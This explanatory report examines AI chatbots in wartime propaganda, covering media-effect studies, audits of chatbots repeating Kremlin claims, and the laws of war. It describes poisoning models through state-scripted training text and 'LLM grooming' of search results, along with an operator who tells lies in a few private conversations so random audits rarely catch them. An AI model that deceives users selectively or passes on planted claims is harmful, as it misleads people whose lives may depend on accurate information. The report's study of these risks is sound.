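According to the title of Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, the propaganda damaged trust in the United States, but polls in the Philippines show no clear sign of this. Mateo (2024), in *Poll*, reported that 75% of Filipinos had "great trust" in the United States in February 2024, before the propaganda was exposed. A year after the exposure, 72% had "much trust", according to Manila Bulletin's *United States gets 'very good' trust rating* (2025). Different pollsters asked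 the two questions, so the small gap means little. The second pollster's net rating, the share with much trust minus the share with little, rose from +58 in April 2025 to +63 in June.

GMA News' *SWS* reported that by June 2026 the same pollster rated trust in the United States only "good". That was two years after the exposure but only four months after the United States went to war with Iran, so the vaccine campaign is an unlikely explanation. Filipinos also had reason to value the alliance because China was pressing its claims in nearby waters, and a country that people need can apparently keep their trust after a scandal that would ruin a radio station.

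National polls could also miss the damage because they measure opinion of a country, while the campaign may have weakened trust in vaccines, including the American ones that arrived later. Public health experts told Reuters that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others. They pointed to Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. After the ruse became public, people attacked polio vaccination campaigns. The formula above leaves out such harm because *V* is only the liar's own loss, so a government that relies on the formula will lie more often than is good for everyone else.

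### Whether an AI source can earn trust

A wartime chatbot could in principle earn a reputation for honesty like the BBC's, but people would find the chatbot harder to check. In experiments that lasted minutes, people learned to distrust a bad AI adviser only when somebody told them the right answers. No experiment seems to have followed an AI source's reputation over months of real news.

People can check some of a chatbot's answers themselves, such as which bridge is open or whether a relative is on a list of prisoners. But on Sobel's reasoning, a dishonest operator would make sure those answers were correct too, so a record of them is weak evidence that the chatbot's answer about who shelled a hospital is true. An admission that the operator's own side had shelled a hospital, made before anyone else could prove it, would be much stronger evidence of honesty.

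A chatbot's record of honesty may also come from a different model or different hidden instructions, since the operator can change either overnight and keep the same name and friendly manner. A broadcaster can change its policy too, but its staff would know, and regular listeners might hear the difference. Ordinary mistakes also make deliberate lies harder to recognize. If an honest chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, people who catch it in a falsehood can't tell whether the operator meant to deceive them. They have less reason to stop trusting it, so the operator has less to lose by lying.

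The biggest obstacle is probably that conversations with a chatbot are private. Everyone who tuned in to a BBC bulletin heard the same words, and Kirkpatrick had to assume that someone would compare versions. A propagandist can set up a chatbot to give true answers to journalists and false ones to people in a single village.

Auditors could make up for part of this by sampling conversations. If they read one in every thousand at random and recognise any lie they see, they have a 99% chance of catching a lie that the chatbot tells in 5,000 conversations, but only a 5% chance of catching one that it tells in 50. Those 50 conversations could reach everyone who has to choose a road out of a village that night. With *d* at 0.9, and if discovery would end all trust in the chatbot, the smaller lie is a net gain once it is worth more than about half a month of influence.

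## Would the experimental effects hold in a foreign population at war?

The effects would probably be much smaller across a whole enemy population, and some people would move away from the persuader's position. Studies of radio and television near conflict lines show that hostile broadcasts can change votes and, in one case, probably drew people into killing. But they also show that people who dislike the broadcaster are hard to persuade, and few of those people may ever talk to the persuader's chatbot.

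The experiments differ from a war in several ways, though not every difference would weaken persuasion.

| In most experiments | In a war | Likely effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers pay people to read or talk | An operator has to win their attention | Weaker |
| People have agreed to take part in a study | They may fear surveillance or a trap | Weaker |
| Participants are British, American, Canadian or Polish, and their country is at peace | They may live anywhere and speak a language the model handles less well | Unclear |
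| Little depends on the answer | A wrong belief can be fatal | Unclear, since people may check more or may grasp at any information |
| Nobody argues the other side | Officials, relatives and neighbours argue it daily | Weaker |
| The source is neutral or unknown | The source may be the enemy | Weaker among opponents |

There is little evidence on whether the effect holds in other languages. Language models also swayed Polish opposition voters, presumably in Polish, so it isn't confined to English speakers. But those voters were choosing their own country's president. Researchers don't seem to have tested conversational AI on people's views of a war their country was fighting at the time.

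### Serbian radio in Croatia

Serbs and Croats fought from 1991 to 1995. For years afterwards, Serbian public radio kept a nationalist tone, and its signal reached some Croatian villages near the border but not others. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) uses this difference as a natural experiment. The researchers tested radio reception in 139 villages and compared how the villages voted in the 2007 parliamentary election.

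Croats listened to Serbian radio. In a street survey of 70 people, only 26% of those in villages with a signal said they never did. Croatian media experts thought that many tuned in for singers from the Yugoslav era and heard the politics between songs.

The broadcasts turned listeners against Serbs. Where the radio was available, extreme Croatian nationalist parties gained 2.3 percentage points, compared with a usual share of about 7%, and graffiti insulting Serbs was about twice as common. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect, so good reception alone doesn't explain the result. Only 16 of the 139 villages had a signal, which is a small sample, but an analysis using estimated signal strength in 417 villages showed an effect in the same direction. DellaVigna and colleagues calculated that about 3% to 4% of the people the radio reached changed their vote because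 of it.

These Croats were overhearing propaganda that the stations aimed at Serbs. A persuader who addressed Croats directly would presumably choose different words, but a laboratory test suggests that this might not prevent a hostile reaction. Eighty Croatian students listened to a 15-minute mix of news and songs. Those who heard Serbian public radio felt colder towards Serbs afterwards and were less willing to work with one. Students who heard B92, an independent Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats, reacted the same way, but less strongly.

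The B92 result suggests that fair reporting may not win over a former enemy. But the mix also included Serbian songs and a mention of war crimes investigations, and the students may have been reacting to those instead of the reporting.

The radio's effect on votes also tended to be smaller in villages that had played an important part in the war or had more disabled veterans. DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that people there already had vivid memories and needed no reminder. During a war, most of the population may not need one either.

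### Russian television in Ukraine

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) examines how Russian television affected voting in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. The elections took place after Russia had annexed Crimea and while the separatist conflict in the east was developing. Because of the terrain, some settlements near the Russian border could receive Russian analogue television and their neighbours could not. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared the two groups using precinct results and a survey of individual voters.

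People who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates were more likely to be swayed, while those already hostile to Russia either weren't swayed or turned further against it. Since the region had historically voted for pro-Russian candidates, the net effect was more support for opponents of the new Ukrainian government. The survey showed that attitudes had changed too, so the channels had done more than get existing supporters to the polls.

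In the British experiments, by contrast, people who began by disagreeing with the model were persuaded more than average. This is partly because someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale has more room to rise than someone who starts at 80. The participants also had no reason to see the model as an enemy.

If supporters and opponents react in opposite directions, the average effect depends on the share of each in the audience. Suppose a broadcast moves sympathisers 8 points towards its sponsor and everyone else 4 points away. In a region where 40% sympathise, the average moves 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 points towards the sponsor. Where only 20% do, it moves 1.6 points away. The two effects cancel when a third of the audience sympathises, so the same broadcast could help Russia in one Ukrainian region and hurt it in another.

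Surveys from the period show that trust in Russian television and viewing of it varied by region. According to openDemocracy, 30% of Ukrainian adults outside Crimea trusted Russia's Channel One at least somewhat, but 62% did in the Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv regions. Kyiv Post's *Russian television not so prevalent in eastern Ukraine, study finds* reports that only 20% of people in the government-held east, and 7.8% in the west, saw political content on Russian television at least once a month.

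### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is weaker evidence about foreign persuaders, because the radio station was domestic and had government backing. But it is a rare case where researchers could test whether broadcasts changed violent conduct. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by Hutu extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in an almost random pattern, so *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) could compare how many people were later prosecuted for taking part in villages with different reception.

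He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10% of the total. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Much of RTLM's influence spread from person to person. He estimated that the broadcasts drew 6,000 people into militia violence in villages with reception and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

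RTLM spread allegations of a Tutsi conspiracy, but it also made clear to listeners that the authorities would not punish Hutus for killing Tutsis or taking their property. That was true for as long as the government lasted, and it may have mattered more to some listeners than the lies did. An enemy using a chatbot could hardly promise anyone impunity at home, although it could promise soldiers decent treatment as prisoners.

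Scott Straus, a political scientist, had already argued that the station's role was much smaller than people assumed. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, makes three main points:

- The signal probably didn't cover the whole country, while the killing did.
- Most of the killing took place in April, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards.
- In his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, about 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. None named it as their main reason. Most had joined after someone approached them face to face.

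The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A man recruited by a neighbour would truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill, even if it had influenced the neighbour. Straus also accepts that RTLM encouraged a few key leaders and strengthened the extremists' position.

*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published later by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, rejects the estimate itself. It points out that radio reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. It also reports that leaving reception out of the statistical model hardly worsened its predictions of where violence occurred.

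Neither objection is decisive. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller than it was, though errors related to terrain could make it look larger or smaller. And a factor responsible for a tenth of the violence might add little to a prediction that already uses poverty, education and many other factors. Still, the estimate of 51,000 is uncertain, and is best treated as a rough indication that the effect was real and limited.

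### When people know who is speaking

Broadcast listeners usually know whose station they are listening to. Most chatbot experiments don't tell participants who is behind the chatbot, and telling people only that they are talking to a machine makes little difference. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot with an AI label moved opinions by 13.1 points and one without it by 12.6. Almost 98% of people who saw the label remembered it afterwards. The experiment ruled out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

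Written messages gave the same result. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey of 1,601 Americans who read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

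A label reading "written by the enemy's army" would give people a reason to be suspicious, which "written by AI" apparently does not. Warning people that a chatbot intended to persuade them did weaken its effect, so that warning is probably a better comparison. But no hostile government ran that chatbot, and experimenters don't seem to have tested one that people knew an enemy state was running. The broadcasting studies suggest that a label naming the enemy would matter most to opponents and least to sympathisers.

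### Foreign campaigns online

A hidden sponsor avoids that suspicion but still needs an audience. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation close to the government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

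By extrapolation, some 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts, but 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts each day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and they were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

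Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's views or votes. Their central estimate was a 0.18-point fall in Trump's vote, with a range from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. The top of that range is about equal to Trump's margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would also have needed to win other states. The study can't establish cause, and it covers only one platform.

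That campaign predates modern language models. *Generative propaganda* examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. After the switch, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found that its articles were still persuasive. AI therefore let the site produce more without losing quality, but there is no sign that the articles became more convincing.

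### What reach does to a 10-point effect

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Attention matters because the average change in a population's opinions equals the share of people who talk to the system, multiplied by the average change in their opinions and the fraction of that change that lasts. If 2% of people talk to it, their opinions move 10 points on a 100-point scale and 40% of the change lasts, the population moves by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points on average.

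The 10 points and the 40% are close to what experiments found after a month, but the 2% is an assumption. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Average shift in the population (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| Only 14% of the change lasts, as in the follow-up after five to ten months | 0.03 |
| People know the sponsor is an enemy, and this halves the effect | 0.04 |
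| Regular conversations keep the change from fading at all | 0.20 |
| Everyone moves 26.1 points, as opponents did in the most persuasive conversations | 0.21 |
| 20% of people talk to the system | 0.80 |
| 50% of people talk to the system | 2.00 |

Reach is the only input that could move the population average by a whole point on its own, and it would have to rise to 25% of the population. At 2% reach, the model would have to move each person it reached by 125 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even a 26.1-point shift that never faded would move the average by only about half a point.

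For an operator who wants a larger effect, the model's arguments therefore matter less than who hears them. Russian television had a monthly political audience of 20% in eastern Ukraine, but it was an established broadcaster in a region with many sympathisers. If the people who choose to talk to an enemy's chatbot already agree with it, as most of the Russian accounts' audience probably did, the real shift will be smaller than the one in the table.

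### When a few people are enough

A national average is the wrong measure if a small group can decide the outcome. If a legislature of 100 members supports military aid to an ally by 52 votes to 48, three members can block the aid by changing sides.

But members of a legislature are probably among the hardest people to persuade. Staff, party leaders and lobbyists compete for their attention, and in the American election experiments, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. An operator might do better with their voters, but would again have trouble reaching them.

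Soldiers are a more promising audience. A soldier who surrenders has to stay persuaded for only a few hours, so it doesn't matter that the effect would have faded in a month. The Russians who wrote to Ukraine's surrender bot had presumably been considering surrender already and mainly needed instructions they could trust. But soldiers may have no phone or signal, and their own side may shoot them if they try to surrender.

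Even in the general population, small percentages can add up to many people. In a country with 10 million adults, 2% is 200,000. If 4% of those changed their behaviour, which is about the share of Croatian listeners who changed their vote, that would be 8,000 people. Their votes would rarely decide a national election, but 8,000 people sending the enemy the positions of air defences would be a disaster. Far fewer people would do that than would change a secret vote, because they could be killed for it. But if only one in a thousand of the 200,000 did it, the enemy would still have 200 informants.

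Governments can also be the decisive group. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) found that a Russian campaign was especially active in certain countries and around the time of a UN General Assembly vote on the invasion. The campaign drew on memories of apartheid, slavery and imperial rule. Five countries voted against the resolution, and 35, including India, South Africa and Pakistan, abstained. The timing suggests that Russia wanted to influence opinion in such countries, but it doesn't show that the posts changed any government's vote. Several of these governments had their own reasons to stay on good terms with Russia.

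### The case for larger effects

The measured results so far favour sceptics such as Simon and DiResta. AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but nobody has yet shown that a wartime campaign using AI changed a population's opinion. Still, one-off experiments and past campaigns could understate what is possible, for several reasons.

Experiments with a single conversation leave out the effect of repetition. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how propagandists already exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts. A language model can reword the message each time, so readers may take it for the view of many independent people. Repetition would help true and false claims alike, so it would give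 an honest operator no particular advantage.

Persuasion could also spread as people talk to each other. In Rwanda, for each person whom the radio drew directly into militia violence, between two and three more joined in neighbouring villages. If opinions spread in the same proportion, the 0.08 points in the calculation would become about 0.3. That is probably too high, because the Rwandan recruiters had weapons and official backing, which people persuaded by a chatbot would lack.

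In the conspiracy experiments, hearing the case against a theory changed what people were willing to post far more than hearing the case for it did. If people behave the same way in a war, true claims might spread further than false ones, even if they were no more convincing in the original conversation. But the posts in the experiments were hypothetical, and someone in a country at war may face prison for sharing an accurate report.

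A campaign can also have effects without persuading anyone. Eady and colleagues note that foreign interference may succeed by provoking a reaction in the target country, such as a loss of faith in elections. The Russian accounts of 2016 may have changed few votes, but Americans argued about them for years. A government that believes enemy chatbots are everywhere might treat honest critics as foreign agents.

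The sceptics' argument about attention applies to an operator who has to attract people to a new chatbot or a fake account. The most serious challenge to it is an operator who can influence the answers of an assistant that half the population already asks about the war. The argument is much weaker in that case, and those people would also have no reason to think that an enemy was answering.

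## Do widely used chatbots repeat war propaganda?

The leading chatbots seldom repeat Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine as fact. They do much worse on claims that reliable news outlets haven't covered, such as obscure stories and claims about events of the last few hours.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the closest widely used equivalents of a truth-constrained model, because the companies behind them train them to be accurate. In some earlier experiments, by contrast, researchers told models to mislead people. People also tend to trust such systems from the start, as the puzzle experiments showed. A propagandist who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answers can therefore benefit from that trust.

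### How propaganda gets into an answer

Chatbots can pick up propaganda from the text they are trained on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of training text for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long overlaps in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copies in the training text.

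To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model called it a democracy. Training on other Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by a smaller amount. Commercial developers train their models differently and don't publish the details, so the size of the effect on ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

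For the war in Ukraine, this problem is probably worst in Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, explains that Russia suppresses content contradicting the state's account, so Russian web pages on these topics mostly give the state's side. The developers therefore filtered their Russian text more heavily.

Live web search is a faster route. The chatbot searches for pages related to the question and writes an answer from them, so an article can affect answers within hours of appearing. Propagandists have an advantage here because their work is free. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI systems from collecting their pages, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey do neither.

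NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, thinks live search has made chatbots less reliable. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. These figures imply that the share of accurate answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. But among the questions the chatbots answered, the share they got wrong rose from 26% to 35%.

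### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites a finding by Viginum, a French government agency, that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers the sites. The sites publish an estimated 3.6 million articles a year in dozens of languages but have few readers. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

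The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded from this that the network was probably writing for AI systems instead of people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The network's purpose is uncertain. It began in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots are unlikely to have been its original target. Dougan's boast isn't evidence of success, since people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*).

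They think data voids, topics on which a search finds little or no reliable material, better explain why the network appears in chatbot answers. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those links came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories, including some about biological laboratories in Armenia. Chatbots seem to cite the network when they can find nothing better. This doesn't rule out a deliberate attempt to influence them, because anyone trying to do that would also choose subjects that nobody else covers.

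The Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on such gaps. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI it had not, but Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had, and mainstream outlets didn't cover the story. Researchers asked Mistral Large, a French model, eight times, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation.

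Few people will ever ask about Volnoye. Suppose half of a population uses an AI assistant, 2% of those users ask about the village, and a third of those who ask are wrongly told the claim is true. The claim then reaches about 0.3% of the population. Even a widely used assistant can spread a planted story to very few people.

Breaking news is more dangerous, because many people ask about an event before there is reliable reporting on it. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that over 850,000 people viewed it in a day. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its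 search results, was also repeating it, and the sources it cited didn't mention the matter.

Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had earlier staged a video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Four of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's Pravda test presented the effigy video as fact. When NewsGuard (2025) tested false claims from June 2025, including some about the Israel-Iran war, chatbots failed 40% of the time.

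### Why the estimates disagree

In NewsGuard's test of the Pravda network's claims, the ten chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear response in 18%. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims and asked about each in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which used ten claims about the news in general, reported that the rate was still over 28% in January 2026.

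A much larger audit had more reassuring results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December, used software to write 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news about Ukraine, and put them to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the nearly 90,000 answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. The share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

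When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time but left it unchallenged in a sizeable minority of answers. No model did best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's account, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

Earlier audits probably found higher rates more because of which claims they chose and how they worded the questions than because they were small. Greene and Shapiro think small size was the main reason those audits overstated the problem. NewsGuard's small samples do make its figures fragile. With 15 claims, replacing one that every chatbot debunks with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the overall rate by almost 7 points, and with ten claims by 10. But a small sample is as likely to make a figure too low as too high.

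The wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. They cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, such as one about the main obstacles to peace. The figure was 18% for slanted questions, such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Someone who already believes the propaganda, and words questions accordingly, is therefore more likely to be shown its sources.

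The scoring method can change a result even more. In GDI's test, both models repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers, but GDI also counted answers that named the source and warned about it. This table shows the rates recalculated from GDI's figures under stricter definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats the claim in any form | 70% | 71% |
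| It repeats the claim without questioning it | 28% | 57% |
| It presents the claim as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models are equally bad by the first definition, but Mistral is twice as bad by the second. Even the lowest figure is double Greene and Shapiro's upper limit of 10%. The two results are compatible because GDI deliberately chose topics that reliable outlets had ignored, and such topics would make up only a small part of a broad sample of questions.

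The results differ again when researchers count citations. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that researchers had found Gemini and other models citing propaganda from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. In September, The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covered a Reporters Without Borders investigation, which found that most chatbots gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian media.

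A chatbot can link to propaganda without supporting it. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites used them to back a false claim. But about a third of the others treated the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave them more credit than they deserved.

Blocking the worst sites may not solve the problem. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, they almost disappeared from the results, but the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before. That comparison covered only 34 answers, too few to detect a modest improvement.

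### Chatbots compared with search engines

Search engines can also lead people to propaganda about a war. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared them with chatbots. Working with NewsGuard, NPR's reporters wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they tried all 30 questions on six chatbots and four search engines.

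The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong.

Chatbots were also less likely than search engines to leave a false claim completely unchallenged. The standard for search engines was low, since a first page with nine false links and one accurate one would have passed. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have worsened the group's results.

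The AI summaries above search results did worse than either chatbots or ordinary links. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Many people see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The objection about rarity is fair and applies to most audits of this kind. They test how chatbots answer researchers' questions about propaganda, but don't measure how often ordinary users ask such questions or what they believe afterwards.

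Some failures were partial. A fake video imitating the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta's chatbot attributed the story to the magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk, but a scorer who gave credit for any caveat would have.

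### Language, and models from Russia and China

Maristany de las Casas found that language made little difference, but his test covered only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The results may differ in Russian. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six models seven questions about Russian narratives on the war, including whether Russia's massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged.

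*Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, mostly gave Kremlin-aligned answers in Russian. In Ukrainian it usually either did the same or refused to answer, and in English it refused. When Samokhodskyi asked in English about Bucha, Alice began with a correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. The model had evidently produced the correct answer before something in the system removed it. Such censorship is more direct than either of the routes described above, because whoever controls the chatbot can do it without planting anything on the web.

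DeepSeek is a Chinese model, and China isn't fighting in Ukraine, so the questions weren't about its own government's war. Its answers were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. In Russian, it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of cases and gave misleading facts in 14%. Those percentages represent two and one of the seven answers, so they are only weak evidence of a difference between languages.

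The evidence on China's own politics is stronger. Waight and colleagues asked commercial Western models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, picked GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as the more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. Across 37 other countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if the country had little press freedom. The team later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. These questions were about leaders and institutions, so the results don't show whether the models repeat false claims about a war.

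The language community a model was adapted for is a poor guide to whether it repeats Russian propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models developed from the same original model through further training for different language communities. The questions covered ten disputed narratives about the war, including the denial of atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol. When the researchers asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly.

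Chatbots can also slant an answer without getting a fact wrong. When asked who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, Grok called the question "highly contentious" and said the answer depended on one's perspective. Samokhodskyi's study criticised this response as false balance. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models can look neutral on factual tests and still consistently favour one side of the war, for example in how they frame events or which place names they use. An audit that counts only false claims would miss this slant.

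## What rules and safeguards apply to AI persuasion in war?

The law of war allows most propaganda, whether it is true or false and whether a person or a language model wrote it. It restricts messages mainly because of the harm they may cause, so even some true statements are unlawful.

### The law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I of 1977 updated the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Its Article 37 permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples. According to Just Security, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding guide by legal experts, takes the view that armies may drop leaflets and broadcast propaganda even when civilians are the audience. In the Lieber Institute's *IHL and Information Operations during Armed Conflict* (2023), two legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross say that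 a warring party may even incite civilians to oppose their own side.

The same article of the Protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to rely on the protection of the law and then betraying that trust. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. A false news report that merely demoralises the enemy is not perfidy.

Other rules limit what a party may communicate:

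- It may not make threats whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians.
- It may not threaten to leave no survivors, or to torture captured soldiers.
- It may not encourage fighters to break the law, for example by attacking civilians.
- It may not misuse the emblems of the Red Cross or the United Nations.
- It may not expose prisoners of war to "insults and public curiosity".

The last rule applies to accurate material too. The Red Cross advisers think publishing prisoners' images, interrogations or private messages is unlawful in many cases, because it can endanger the prisoners and their families. Ukraine's videos of captured Russians could raise this problem.

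The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, though they can dispute which rules qualify. Customary law arises from what states consistently do and accept as a legal obligation.

The Genocide Convention applies to a much smaller set of messages. It makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable and defines genocide by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group (United Nations, 2023). A radio station that calls for such killing is plainly speaking in public, but it is less clear whether a chatbot making the same call in thousands of private conversations is too, although its operator might be guilty of complicity or another crime. States can also limit how others enforce the treaty. The Congressional Research Service (1985) described a proposed US reservation requiring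 every party's consent before a dispute under the treaty could be heard. The United States adopted a version of it when it ratified the treaty in 1988.

### A treaty ban on propaganda for war

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is worded more broadly: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." But the treaty defines neither "propaganda" nor "war". In *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*, Aswad (2023) asks whether the ban covers only direct calls for war or also content that makes people more willing to accept war, and whether the content has to be misleading.

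The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the treaty, limits the ban in *General Comment 11* (1983) to propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or a breach of the peace. The comment exempts advocacy of self-defence, and most governments at war claim to be defending themselves.

Seventeen of the treaty's 173 parties have also limited or qualified their acceptance of Article 20. Finland, for example, rejected the ban on war propaganda because it might endanger freedom of expression, according to the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017). The United States' *Reservations and Declarations* rule out any measure under the article that would restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

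In July 2022, the EU's General Court relied partly on Article 20 when it upheld the EU's suspension of the Russian state broadcaster RT. It interpreted the article as covering repeated, concerted statements in support of an ongoing illegal war, especially from media the aggressor controls. Aswad points out that the court did not examine Article 19, the covenant's main protection for free expression.

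### Three messages under these rules

An army may lawfully use a chatbot to tell enemy soldiers truthfully how to surrender and to try to persuade them that their war is lost. It may not use the chatbot to threaten that it will take no prisoners after midnight. If the army promises safety in order to draw soldiers into the open and shoot them, it commits perfidy. Using a surrender chatbot is therefore lawful only if the troops who receive the prisoners keep the promises made through it.

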